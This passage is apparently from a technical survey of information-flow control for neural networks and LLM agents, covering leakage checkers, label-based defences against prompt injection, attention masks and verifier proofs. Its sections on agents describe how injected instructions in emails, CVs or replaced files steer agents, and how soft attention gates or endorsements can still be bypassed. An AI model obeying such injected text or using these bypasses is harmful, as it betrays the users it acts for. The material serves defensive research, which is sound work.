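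Some operators select or overwrite elements at positions given by another tensor. They need their own rules because a position can carry information, as in Smith's program that writes a 1 at a secret position in an array. When the positions are constants, the checker can determine exactly which elements move. It flags randomly drawn numbers because a rule must assume that they could take any value.

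Like a type system, the checker is sound but rejects some harmless models, such as a graph that adds one of Bob's numbers to Ann's row and then subtracts it.

### What the survey found

Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on models from the ONNX Community, a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They selected the 519 repositories with permissive licences and kept the 8-bit and 16-bit versions of each model, which gave 1,680 files totalling about a terabyte. Even the largest models each took less than 30 minutes to check on a machine with 32 virtual processors.

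The checker proved that 361 of the files (21 percent) have no leakage between users, and it found leakage in 269 (16 percent). The other 1,050 files, nearly two-thirds of the collection, got no verdict. The label check could run only on valid ONNX files whose tensor sizes were all fixed in advance. The model also had to process requests in batches, with a known dimension for the separate requests, and the checker needed a rule for every operator in the graph.

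Küchler and colleagues traced the leakage, which they describe as unintended, to a single standard operator, DynamicQuantizeLinear. Quantisation saves memory and time by rounding numbers to a small set of levels, here 256. The operator chooses the levels while the model runs, by finding the smallest and largest numbers in the entire tensor, including every request in the batch, and spacing the levels evenly between them.

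For example, suppose the numbers in Ann's row run from 0 to 1 and one of them is 0.4. If Bob's numbers lie in the same range, the levels are 1/255 apart and 0.4 falls exactly on one of them. If Bob's row contains a 10, the levels are 10/255 apart and the operator rounds 0.4 to about 0.392, so Bob's request has changed Ann's number. In the shadow tensor, the range has both users' labels, and so does every number that the operator rounds.

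This influence is real, but labels don't measure its size. The shift may vanish in later layers or change a word in Ann's answer. Küchler and colleagues consider the leak potentially difficult to exploit. For an operator that computed a separate range for each row, the same rules would not mix the users' labels.

### What the proof assumes about the server

Each of the 361 proofs covers one set of input sizes. A graph can behave differently with a larger batch or longer text, so Küchler and colleagues advise checking every variant that a company deploys. The checker can't handle models whose tensor sizes depend on the users' data. The proofs also treat the sizes of inputs and outputs as public, although a server can hide them by padding.

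The proof covers the graph, not the running system that sends users their answers. Küchler and colleagues assume that the compiler translates the graph faithfully, that the server returns each answer to the right person, and that nothing leaks through the software that stores a conversation's state between steps. The assumption about translation is substantial because other programs often rewrite a graph to make it faster. Louloudakis and Rajan (2025), in *OODTE*, note that nobody had thoroughly investigated whether the default tool for this job, the ONNX Optimizer, preserves a model's accuracy. They built a tool to test this, but tests can't replace a proof that links the graph to the machine code, such as the one for seL4. The analysis also excludes timing and the rounding differences that arise when a chip adds the same numbers in a different order for a different batch size.

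### Labels on a whole model call

The checker can separate Ann's request from Bob's, but not the sentences within Ann's request from one another. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *GIF* that any token in a prompt may influence any token in the answer, unless the network's design blocks some of the paths. Many researchers therefore treat the whole model call as one operation and give its output the join of the labels of everything in the context, which is all the text the model receives. In effect, they apply the rule for a dense layer to the entire network.

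They use this rule mainly for agents, programs that let a language model call tools, for instance to read email or transfer money. The agent adds each tool's result to the context, and the model then chooses the next call. An email or web page can contain text that the model follows as if it were an instruction from the user, which security researchers call prompt injection. Here the source is the untrusted text, and the observed output is the agent's sequence of actions.

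*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft agent that attaches an integrity label and a confidentiality label to every message and tool result. The confidentiality label can be a list of permitted readers. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read text that draws on both. Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels against a policy. One policy allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the choice of tool and the relevant arguments are trusted. Another allows data to be sent out only if every recipient is a permitted reader.

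In a simple agent, these labels soon become too restrictive. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarize recent emails and send the summary to a manager. Anyone can write an email, so the text of the emails has the label U (untrusted). New text can only raise the label of a context, so once the emails enter it, every later response also has the label U, and the policy may block the message to the manager even if all the emails are harmless. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion, in which every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels stop being useful.

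One remedy, which Costa and colleagues describe from earlier work by Siddiqui and colleagues, is to find a smaller set of messages that is enough to produce a similar response, then run the model again on those messages alone. The new response needs only the labels of those messages. But the choice of messages may depend on the text that was left out, so that text could still influence the new response.

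### Keeping untrusted text out of the planner's context

FIDES avoids most of the problem by storing untrusted text in variables. When a tool returns data whose label would raise the label of the context, FIDES saves the data in memory and shows only a variable name to the model that chooses actions, which Costa and colleagues call the planner. The planner can pass this name to another tool without seeing the data. Simon Willison proposed the underlying idea in 2023, in a design where one language model uses tools and a second, quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools.

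With these parts, an agent can summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague in three steps:

```
emails  = read_emails(3)
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise these", emails)
send_message(colleague, summary)
```

The planner's context contains the user's request and the names "emails" and "summary", but none of the text of the emails. The emails therefore can't influence whether the agent sends a message or who receives it, but they can still influence its content. For example, an email could cause the quarantined model to return an empty summary. A stricter policy could require the message itself to be trusted, but that would block the task.

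Other tasks need a decision that depends on the untrusted text. If the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting that the emails propose, the planner's next step depends on whether they propose one. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no and record this restriction in the label. A policy may then let the answer influence a consequential action, because the emails have contributed at most one bit. A choice from eight options would contribute at most three bits. This form of declassification for integrity is usually called endorsement. The limit applies to each answer, so a long series of questions could let through much more.

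Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published a similar design, CaMeL, in the same year. Girrens and Wang (2026) explain in *SPA* that CaMeL's planner turns the user's request into a complete program before any tool runs. A quarantined model extracts values from untrusted text while the program runs, and the planner never sees these values. Each value has a record of its source and permitted recipients, and each tool has its own rules for checking these records. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compare CaMeL with FIDES in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. CaMeL's planner can't revise its plan in response to tool results, whereas the FIDES planner may open a variable and accept a higher label on its context, which limits its later actions.

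### Security and task completion

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated settings. Without policy checks, prompt injection succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES. With the checks on, it never succeeded against either. These counts exclude cases that AgentDojo scored as successful attacks but Costa and colleagues judged harmless, permitted by the policy or already blocked.

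The labels in this test were unusually favourable, because Costa and colleagues labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. The perfect score is good evidence that FIDES enforces its policies when the labels are right, but it doesn't show much about how well a company would label its own data.

The next table shows the percentage of tasks that the agents completed when nobody attacked them. All the agents used GPT-4o, a language model from 2024.

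| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

With checks on, FIDES beat the ordinary agent everywhere except in travel, where the policy allowed many of the tools even in an untrusted context and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. Using OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised the travel score from 41 to 68 percent. Other failures were intentional, since several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent.

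Later work found similar drops in task completion. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands reran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. It completed 32 of the 48 runs with its policy checks off and 18 with them on. They report that their own system resisted all 105 attacks in the Slack setting, but that its checks cut completed tasks from 15 to 8 out of 21. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova let a model that has read untrusted data keep using tools, subject to its labels.

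Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, goes further than CaMeL by checking the complete plan before any tool runs. It also covers agents that remember results between requests. Suppose an agent saves an invoice on Monday and the user tells it on Tuesday to pay "the invoice we discussed". SPA keeps the invoice's label with the saved copy and shows the planner only a description of the contents. Attack success fell to 0 percent on AgentDojo and 0.2 percent on a version with several successive requests. Task completion on AgentDojo dropped from 53 to 29 percent when Girrens and Wang turned on the label checks, mainly because many legitimate tasks require an agent to act on outside data.

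Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to label-based agents. Many commercial agents ask a person to approve each consequential action, yet benchmarks treat unprotected agents as if every action had approval. They propose counting how often an agent needs human intervention, and they built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner is given the labels and policies. Prudentia can ask the user to endorse a piece of text instead of approving each action that follows from it, so a to-do list with ten items needs one question instead of ten. On AgentDojo, it needed up to 1.9 times fewer interventions than FIDES, and with no interventions it completed up to 9 percent more tasks. The evaluation assumed that the user approves every request in a successful run. In practice, a person who endorses a long email has to notice any hidden instruction in it.

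### The influence that remains

Costa and colleagues show that FIDES can enforce explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. Suppose an agent starts with stored data d₁ and makes a sequence of tool calls, and let g be the combined effect of those calls on stored data. Explicit secrecy requires g(d₁) and g(d₂) to have the same public part for every d₂ that has the same public part as d₁. This condition applies the same calls to d₁ and d₂, although an agent that started from d₂ might have made different calls.

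Suppose a program reads a secret salary and posts "done" on a public page only if the salary is above 50,000. Either action alone, posting "done" or posting nothing, has the same public effect whatever the salary is, so the program satisfies explicit secrecy. But anyone who can see the page learns whether the salary is above 50,000, which is an implicit flow. Costa and colleagues don't cover implicit flows because preventing them, which noninterference requires, would essentially forbid an agent from taking any publicly visible action after reading a secret. Their model also leaves out timing.

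CaMeL has no comparable theorem, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in its tracking. When a branch depends on a secret, CaMeL raises a variable's label only if the assignment to that variable runs, so it misses the leak that Denning described in 1976, where skipping an assignment reveals information about the secret. They also found that untrusted text could become trusted when a program inserted it into a longer string.

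LLMbda is a small programming language for agents in which every value and every conversation has a label. If a program tries to add a message to a public conversation inside a branch that depends on a secret, the interpreter stops it. A proof checked in Lean establishes noninterference for every program that doesn't use endorsement, including programs that a model writes while the agent runs.

Language models generate words by random sampling, so the theorem compares probabilities. If two starting points look alike to an observer and the program always finishes, every visible result has the same probability in both cases. If some runs don't finish, the differences in probability across all visible results add up to at most the sum of the two probabilities of not finishing. For example, if those probabilities are 2 and 4 percent, the differences add up to at most 6 percentage points.

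The theorem holds whatever the language model's weights, because it does not require the model to ignore any part of its context. It assumes that each response depends only on the conversation the agent sends. A service whose quantisation step mixes requests would violate this assumption, because two calls that the agent keeps separate could influence each other when processed in the same batch.

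A programmer can also deliberately let untrusted data through by endorsing it. Garby and colleagues' test agent, Randori, may endorse particular values when it writes its plan, before it has seen any outside data. A second theorem shows that such endorsements can't cause secrets to leak, but they do allow untrusted data to influence actions. Across three language models, attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs on the banking tasks. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file. With endorsement off, the policy blocks this attack, but the agent completes fewer tasks (with Qwen3.7-plus, 30 of 48 instead of 36).

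The overall success rate makes the labels look more important than they were. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the plan for the user's task would never contain the tool call the attacker needed, so planning before reading the data was generally enough to stop the attack, even without labels. The other 47 are a better test of the label checks. They include cases where the plan is correct but an attacker supplies one of the values, such as the account number for a payment. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what influences an agent, mentions Agent-Sentry, a system that tracks this kind of influence on sensitive tool arguments.

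Štorek and colleagues take a different approach, which is to measure how strongly each part of a prompt influences the output. Their method, GIF, considers small changes to the vectors that represent a stretch of text and estimates how much information about those changes an observer could get from the model's next word. It approximates the model near the given prompt by a linear function with random noise. In one dimension, if the output moves by a for each unit of change, the changes have variance τ and the noise has variance 1, the flow is

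½ log₂(1 + τa²) bits.

It is 0 when a = 0 and 1 bit when τa² = 3.

In one example, an agent screens job applications, and one CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000. GIF attributes 82 bits of flow to that instruction, 27 to the employer's own criteria and 16 to the rest of the text. A policy can then block an action only when the flow from untrusted text is too large, rather than whenever any flow is possible. On three benchmarks, GIF flagged nearly all the violations.

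Štorek and colleagues proved in Lean that, under smoothness assumptions, the estimate doesn't understate the flow from sufficiently small changes. But an attacker can make a much larger change by replacing the whole text. In the network N(p, s) = p + ReLU(s − 2), small changes around s = 0 don't change the output, so the local flow is 0 bits, yet setting s to 3 raises the output by 1. A score of zero at one prompt therefore doesn't establish noninterference.

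## Networks designed so that a path does not exist

In an ordinary transformer, every position can use information from all earlier ones, so a label checker must assume that any word in the prompt may have influenced the answer. Designers can remove some of these connections. If no path leads from a source to the output, the source cannot influence the output whatever the weights are, so a proof of this still holds after retraining. Attention is the easiest place to remove a path because it is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions.

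### Blocking attention from a span of text

An attention head gets its weights by applying the softmax to a score for each pair of positions. Adding −∞ to a score before the softmax makes the weight exactly 0, because e raised to −∞ is 0. Most language models use a set of these additions, called a mask, to stop positions from reading later text.

Russinovich adds the rule that no position outside a marked span may read a position inside it, in any head of any layer. Suppose a loan file has six tokens, and the third and fourth state the applicant's ethnicity. Each row below shows what one position can read, and the dots mark the connections that the rule removes.

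```
                    1  2  3  4  5  6
position 1          x
position 2          x  x
position 3 (span)   x  x  x
position 4 (span)   x  x  x  x
position 5          x  x  .  .  x
position 6          x  x  .  .  x  x
```

The proof compares two runs with the same text outside the span and different text of equal length inside it. It works by induction over the layers:

- Before the first layer, the vector at each position depends only on the token there and on the position's number. Outside the span, both are the same in the two runs.
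- Suppose the vectors outside the span are still equal after some layer. The next layer computes each of them from its own previous value and from the positions it may read, which are all outside the span. The inputs are equal, so the results are too.

The vectors outside the span are therefore equal after every layer. Position 6 can read position 5, but position 5 has received nothing from the span. The model computes its next token from the last position, and each token it generates takes a new position outside the span. So the whole answer is the same in both runs, provided the random draws are the same.

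Russinovich's theorem also requires execution to be deterministic and batch-invariant (unaffected by other requests in the batch). Otherwise, rounding could make the computed numbers differ between the two runs, even though the runs agree in exact arithmetic.

Five of the ten models that Russinovich tested also have recurrent layers, which pass a running state from each position to the next. A mask can't block this channel. Suppose each state is half the previous state plus the current input, and the inputs are 4, 6 and 1, with the 6 in the span. The states are 4, 8 and 5, so the third depends on the 6. Russinovich therefore computes the states a second time as if the span's inputs were absent, and positions outside the span use these new states. In the example, they are 4, 2 and 2.

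The largest of the ten models, gpt-oss-120B, needed another change. In its mixture-of-experts design, each block contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The activations outside the span stayed identical to the last bit only when the software computed all the experts, not just the chosen ones. This is probably because software normally processes the tokens assigned to each expert together, so a token in the span can change the size of an expert's group and therefore how the other tokens' results are rounded.

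Russinovich runs four tests on each model, using the software that will serve it:

- Replacing the span with other text of the same length must leave every activation outside it identical to the last bit.
- The attention weight from outside positions to the span must be exactly 0.
- On documents with no marked span, the new mask must change nothing.
- The masked model must fail to answer eight questions about facts that appear only in the span, all of which the ordinary model answers correctly.

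All ten models passed the tests, which check on examples whether a real system meets the theorem's conditions. A software fault that appears only at unusual text lengths could go undetected, so the evidence for a running server is weaker than the theorem.

The theorem requires equal lengths because a longer span moves all the later tokens to higher position numbers, which the model uses to compute attention. Replacing "flu" with "chronic kidney disease" could therefore change the answer, even though no position outside the span attends to either phrase. The span's location can also reveal information, for instance if only applicants with a criminal record have an extra field in their file. With the mask on, simple classifiers trained on the model's activations could locate the span nearly every time, but they guessed its content no better than chance.

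Reusing saved attention data can also break the guarantee. Servers often save this data for the start of a conversation to avoid recomputing it. If the span was visible when the data was computed, the saved data for later positions already contains some of the span's content, and applying the mask afterward doesn't remove it. Russinovich recommends separate saved data for users with different permissions. Untrusted text could also escape its span by including the closing marker, which a server can prevent by using random markers.

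Even when the mask works correctly, it only blocks text that somebody has marked. A lender could prove that its model didn't use an applicant's stated ethnicity, but the applicant's postcode might still indicate it. The model also can't use the marked text, so the mask doesn't help an agent that has to summarise an untrusted web page. Training a model to ignore marked text is no substitute for the mask. When Russinovich trained models this way, changing the marked text still altered their scores on all 40 test documents.

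### A theorem that contradicts its mask

*Can AI Keep a Secret?* (Gupta, 2025) proposes Contextual Integrity Verification (CIV), a design that uses a mask for prompts that mix several sources. Each token has a trust level, and a cryptographic signature prevents attackers from changing it. The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, has the highest level, followed by the user, tools, documents and the web. The main goal is to keep low-trust text, such as an instruction hidden in a web page, from influencing high-trust positions.

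Let Tᵢ be the trust level of position i. When position i tries to read position j, the printed mask adds

- 0 if Tᵢ ≥ Tⱼ, which permits it
- −∞ if Tᵢ < Tⱼ, which forbids it.

According to Gupta's theorem, if a position p has less trust than a position q (T_p < T_q), the final vector at q doesn't depend on the input at p. This requires that q can't read p. But the mask lets q read p, because setting i = q and j = p gives Tᵢ > Tⱼ, so its first line applies. The mask only stops p from reading q. Yet Gupta asserts in the proof that the weight with which q reads p is 0.

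The next table applies both rules to the trust levels in one of Gupta's examples. It leaves out the usual ban on reading later text.

| Reading position | May read under the printed mask | May read if the theorem is to hold |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (100) | System prompt, user, web | System prompt |
| User (80) | User, web | System prompt, user |
| Web (20) | Web | System prompt, user, web |

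The theorem is false for the mask as printed. If an agent fetches a web page (level 20) and the user then sends a second message (level 80), the mask lets the message attend to the page. The error is easy to miss in a short prompt, because the system prompt comes first and can't attend to later text anyway.

Reversing the inequality makes the theorem true, and the same induction over layers that works for a marked span proves it. The model's answer would still be unprotected. In CIV, a generated token gets the lowest trust level of any text before it, so once a web page is in the context, the answer has level 20. Under the corrected mask, a position with level 20 can read everything, including an instruction hidden in the page. Russinovich also notes that CIV lets the model read untrusted text while it generates. The printed mask would be worse, since the answer could draw only on the web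 page and itself, not on the user's question.

The printed mask does protect confidentiality, which is another of Gupta's goals. Neither a user's message nor the answer to it has access to the system prompt, so the answer can't reveal the prompt. In Gupta's experiment, none of 346 attack prompts succeeded against a protected version of Llama-3-8B, while about half succeeded against the ordinary model. The printed mask may explain part of this result, because attacks that try to extract the system prompt should fail under it. The code may also use a different rule from the one in the paper.

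### Biases that only weaken attention

Some defences reduce a model's attention to untrusted text without cutting it off, so the model can still summarise a web page or extract facts from it. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each attention head a set of learned gates, one for each combination of the type of token that is attending and the type it attends to (trusted, untrusted or part of the chat format). The gate multiplies the attention weight by a number between 0 and 1, and the head then rescales all the weights to add up to 1.

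Suppose a head gives a trusted and an untrusted token the same score, so each has a weight of 0.5. If the untrusted token's gate is 0.1, the weights become 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91 and 0.1/1.1 ≈ 0.09. An attacker can make the weights equal again by finding a wording that raises the untrusted token's score by ln 10, about 2.3. A hard mask would keep the untrusted token's weight at 0 for any finite score.

The gates cut the success rate of the strongest automated attack that uses only the model's responses from 97 to 10 percent on GPT-OSS-20B and from 99 to 1 percent on Llama-3.3-70B. An attacker with access to the weights of GPT-OSS-20B still succeeded half the time after using about three times as much computation as the unprotected model required. In Gupta's tests, replacing the hard mask with a soft one let 1.2 percent of attacks through.

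*Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) also adds learned biases to the attention scores, based on where each token came from. It reports attack success rates near zero on four sets of prompt injections. Its stated goal allows untrusted text to influence the output, as long as the model doesn't follow instructions in that text. This suits an assistant that has to read web pages, but comparing two runs can't show that a model meets this goal, because the answer might change when the model legitimately uses facts on the page.

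### Models with removable parts

The source can also be a body of training data. Suppose a company trains a coding assistant on all its internal repositories, but each engineer is allowed to see only some of them. An engineer might then receive suggestions copied from a repository they aren't allowed to see. Training a separate model for every possible set of permissions would prevent this, but with 50 repositories there are 2⁵⁰ possible sets, about 10¹⁵.

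Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, adapt noninterference to this problem. They divide the training data D into domains, such as one for each repository, and an access policy a lists the domains that a user may see. Let M_D(a, x) be the probabilities that a model trained on D assigns to the possible outputs for a query x. The model satisfies noninterference for policy a if

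M_D(a, x) = M_D′(a, x) for every query x and all D and D′ that agree on the domains in a.

Each of the two runs now includes training. If the company replaced a forbidden repository with entirely different code and retrained the model, the model's suggestions to the engineer would have to stay the same.

Tiwari and colleagues start from a model trained on public data and leave its weights fixed. For each domain, they train a small add-on module, or expert, on that domain's data alone. When a query arrives, a gate selects the most relevant experts that the user may access, usually three, and the system combines their outputs. An ordinary mixture-of-experts router would be unsafe here because it learns from all the training data, so its choice among the permitted experts could depend on data the user may not access.

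Two of their three gates avoid this problem. One needs the user to name the relevant domain, then ranks the permitted experts by their past performance on text from that domain. The other turns the start of the query into a vector and compares it with a vector for each permitted domain. The third saves time by clustering the domains in advance, but with this gate forbidden data can still influence the output.

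Tiwari and colleagues calculate the centre of each cluster from permitted domains only, but they form the clusters from all the domains. Suppose each domain is a point on a line, with permitted domains A and B at 0 and 4 and forbidden domain C at 10. Sorting them into two clusters gives {A, B} and {C}, so the system uses the experts for A and B for a query at 1. If different data moved C to 5, the clusters would be {A} and {B, C}, and the system would use only A's expert for the same query. Changing forbidden data has changed the output, so this gate violates their own definition. Clustering only the permitted domains for each policy would fix this.

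The modular design keeps most of the benefit of the extra data. Tiwari and colleagues tested it with 50 Reddit forums as domains and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. For users with access to every forum, perplexity was about 38 percent lower than with the public model alone. With an unprotected model trained on everything, it was 48 percent lower. The design increased response time by at most 1.9 percent, but only with three graphics processors, one for each active expert.

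They also propose a weaker version for future work, in which forbidden data may change the probability of any set of outputs by at most a factor of e^ε. With ε = 0.1, a probability of 20 percent could rise to about 22 percent. This form of approximate noninterference limits ratios of probabilities instead of differences between outputs.

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built FlexOlmo for organisations that want to contribute to a language model without handing over their data. Each data owner receives a copy of a public model with 7 billion parameters and trains one expert on private data, while the attention layers and the public expert stay fixed. The final model combines the public expert with seven others and has 37 billion parameters. An owner can later withdraw by removing its expert, which Shi and colleagues say guarantees that its data is completely removed.

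Whether this is true depends on the router. FlexOlmo's router has one row of numbers for each expert and scores an expert by multiplying its row with the token's vector. Each owner trains a row using only their own private data and the public model. Suppose a token scores 3 for the news expert, 2 for the public expert and 1 for the mathematics expert. Removing the news expert and its row leaves the other scores at 2 and 1, as they would be if the news archive had never been used. The guarantee holds in this version because none of the remaining weights depends on the archive.

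Shi and colleagues also describe an optional step that breaks the guarantee. After combining the experts, they tune all the router's rows together on public text. To choose some of this text, each owner trains a classifier to recognise public documents that resemble their private data. The news archive therefore influences which documents the router learns from, and so it can influence the rows for the public and mathematics experts. This influence is probably small, but it remains after the news expert is removed, so the removal is no longer complete under the two-run definition. Leaving out the step preserves the guarantee but lowers the average score on 31 tasks from 52.4 to 51.3. Repeating the tuning after each withdrawal, without the departing owner's expert and chosen documents, would also restore the guarantee, but dropping an expert would then require further training.

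Shi and colleagues tested withdrawal by removing the news expert. Scores on news writing fell, while scores on unrelated tasks hardly changed. The drop shows that the expert was useful for news, but an unchanged score can't show that no influence remains. They also tried to extract training documents by giving the models the first 32 tokens of mathematics documents. The full model closely reproduced the next part of 0.7 percent of them. The public model did so for 0.1 percent, although it had never seen the mathematics data, because some openings have a predictable continuation. A match therefore doesn't prove influence. Similarly, removing an owner's expert doesn't remove facts that the model also learned from someone else's data.

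The argument for removable experts fails if the shared weights learn from the data that someone may later want to remove. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a model that keeps hazardous knowledge in separate experts, which a developer can delete before releasing the model. On the base model, deletion followed by a light round of unlearning (further training meant to erase knowledge) removed about as much of the hazardous knowledge as the strongest existing unlearning methods. The extra step suggests that some of the knowledge may have remained in the shared weights. The evidence for its removal is a low score on a test of hazardous knowledge, which does not prove that the data has no influence.

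### Transformers with few connections

A designer can also remove connections throughout a network without deciding in advance which influences to block. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they set most of the weights in every matrix to exactly 0, keeping only the largest. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. At that sparsity, a neuron with 2,000 inputs in an ordinary model would have about two.

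Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that were equally good at predicting code. The circuit for quotation marks uses two neurons and one attention head. It uses nine of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the network.

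Small circuits can reveal influences that nobody intended. In another model, the circuit for closing nested lists estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that an unmatched bracket in a comment would raise this average, although comments don't affect what a program does. When they added such a comment, the model closed a simple list with two brackets instead of one.

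These results don't prove that everything outside a circuit lacks influence. Gao and colleagues tested each circuit by replacing the activations of all other components with their averages, and accepted the circuit if its average error on the task stayed below a limit. Passing this test shows only a tolerant version of claim (a), the weakest of the three claims about a component, and only for the examples in the task. They acknowledge that full confidence would require a stricter test.

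Sparse weights make it useful to track labels with a rule that skips zeros, though such a rule rarely helps in ordinary networks. But a path can still exist between most pairs of components. If each number depends directly on three numbers in the previous layer, it can depend on up to 3⁸ = 6,561 numbers eight layers back, which is more than the width of many small models. The residual stream also stays mostly nonzero, and transformers usually rescale each vector by a quantity computed from all its entries, which makes each rescaled entry depend on all the others. To prove noninterference from the connections alone, a designer would have to remove every path from the source to the output, as the attention mask does.

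Sparse models are more likely to help methods that do examine the weights, because those methods would have fewer connections to check. To prove that only nine of the 41 connections matter for quotation marks, a verifier would have to bound the effect of the other 32 over a stated set of inputs. In an ordinary model, a single neuron can have thousands of connections. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits understandable, and they don't expect sparse models to match the most capable models.

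## Solver proofs that an input does not affect a trained network

Label tracking ignores the values of the weights, so it can't recognise an input whose effect the weights cancel. Neural network verifiers use those values. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the standard task. A user supplies a network, a region of inputs and a property the output should have, and the verifier searches the region for an input whose output violates the property. It returns "sat" (satisfiable) if it finds such a counterexample, "unsat" if it proves none exists, and "unknown" if it can do neither.

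Most research on verifiers concerns local robustness, meaning that a classifier gives the same class to every input within a small distance of a chosen example. Verifiers can also prove noninterference if the user gives them two copies of the network.

### How a verifier reasons about weights

Weighted sums are easy to reason about because they are linear. The difficulty comes from the ReLU, y = max(0, z), which follows one straight line for negative z and another for positive z. Suppose a verifier has established that z lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. An exact encoding then describes the ReLU with four inequalities and a switch a, which must be 0 or 1:

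- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a is 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ z, and since y ≥ z, y = z. If a is 0, the inequality y ≤ u·a becomes y ≤ 0, and since y ≥ 0, y = 0. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Guarding the Privacy of Label-Only Access to Neural Network Classifiers*, pass this encoding to a general-purpose solver for linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. In the worst case, the solver has to try every combination of switch values, and each additional ReLU doubles the number of combinations.

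Bound propagation avoids this search by calculating a range that is certain to contain each neuron's value. The simplest version uses intervals. In an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and a layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. Both y₁ and y₂ lie in [−2, 2], so interval arithmetic puts y₁ + y₂ in [−4, 4]. But y₁ + y₂ equals 2x₁, which lies in [−2, 2]. The calculated range is too wide because the intervals don't record that y₁ and y₂ depend on the same inputs.

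Linear bound propagation, the basis of a method called CROWN, keeps this information. It bounds each neuron from above and below by linear functions of the network's inputs, so x₂ cancels in the example. A ReLU whose input z may have either sign still needs an approximation:

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), where λ is any number from 0 to 1.

For l = −1 and u = 1, the upper line is (z + 1)/2. At z = 0 it allows values up to 0.5, although the ReLU outputs 0. These errors accumulate across layers and can make the final bounds too loose to prove a true claim.

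Branch and bound removes these errors step by step. The verifier picks a ReLU and treats z ≥ 0 and z < 0 as separate cases. In each case the ReLU is linear and needs no approximation. If the bounds are still too loose in one case, the verifier splits that case again at another ReLU. Bound propagation alone is sound but incomplete, and enough splitting makes it complete. The number of cases can grow exponentially, so α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, calculates bounds for thousands of them at once on a graphics processor.

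### Two copies of one network

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, apply self-composition to networks. They duplicate every neuron and connection, then treat the two copies as one larger network. To test noninterference, we give both copies the same public input p and let their secret inputs, s and s′, vary independently. The query is

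Are there p, s and s′ in the domain with |N(p, s) − N(p, s′)| > δ?

An "unsat" result proves approximate noninterference with tolerance δ, or exact noninterference if δ = 0. If the result is "sat", the solver also returns a pair of inputs that violates this property, which anyone can check by running the network on both.

For example, take

N(p, s) = ReLU(p + s + 2) − ReLU(s + 1), with p and s between 0 and 1.

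Label tracking gives the output the label {p, s}, so it can't rule out an influence of s. Interval bounds can't rule it out either. The first term lies in [2, 4] and the second in [1, 2], which puts the output in [2 − 2, 4 − 1] = [0, 3]. Two runs could differ by as much as 3 without violating these bounds.

Symbolic linear bounds prove the claim. Both weighted sums are positive everywhere in the domain, so each ReLU passes its input on unchanged:

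N(p, s) = (p + s + 2) − (s + 1) = p + 1

The same calculation for the second copy also gives p + 1, so the difference is exactly 0. Both copies must use the same symbol p for this to work. The true range of each output is [1, 2], and knowing only that range would leave a possible difference of up to 1.

The proof is valid only for its domain. If s can be as low as −3, then N(0, −3) = ReLU(−1) − ReLU(−2) = 0, whereas N(0, 0) = 2 − 1 = 1. A verifier that finds this pair disproves noninterference on the larger domain.

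Other cancellations require case splits. The network p + ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) − s always outputs p, but if s ranges from −1 to 1, the sign of each ReLU's input is uncertain. Even with the best slopes, the linear bounds only place the output between p − ½ and p + ½, so they cannot rule out a difference of up to 1 between two runs with the same p. The formula becomes p + s − 0 − s = p when s ≥ 0, and p + 0 + s − s = p when s < 0. Splitting on the sign of s in both runs gives four cases, and the difference is 0 in each.

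Until recently, queries that compare two runs of a network were awkward to write. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) that VNN-LIB, the standard language for queries to verifiers, could refer to only one network at a time, and that properties comparing runs needed special tools. Version 2.0, released in 2026, allows several copies of a network in one query.

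### Early proofs of causal fairness

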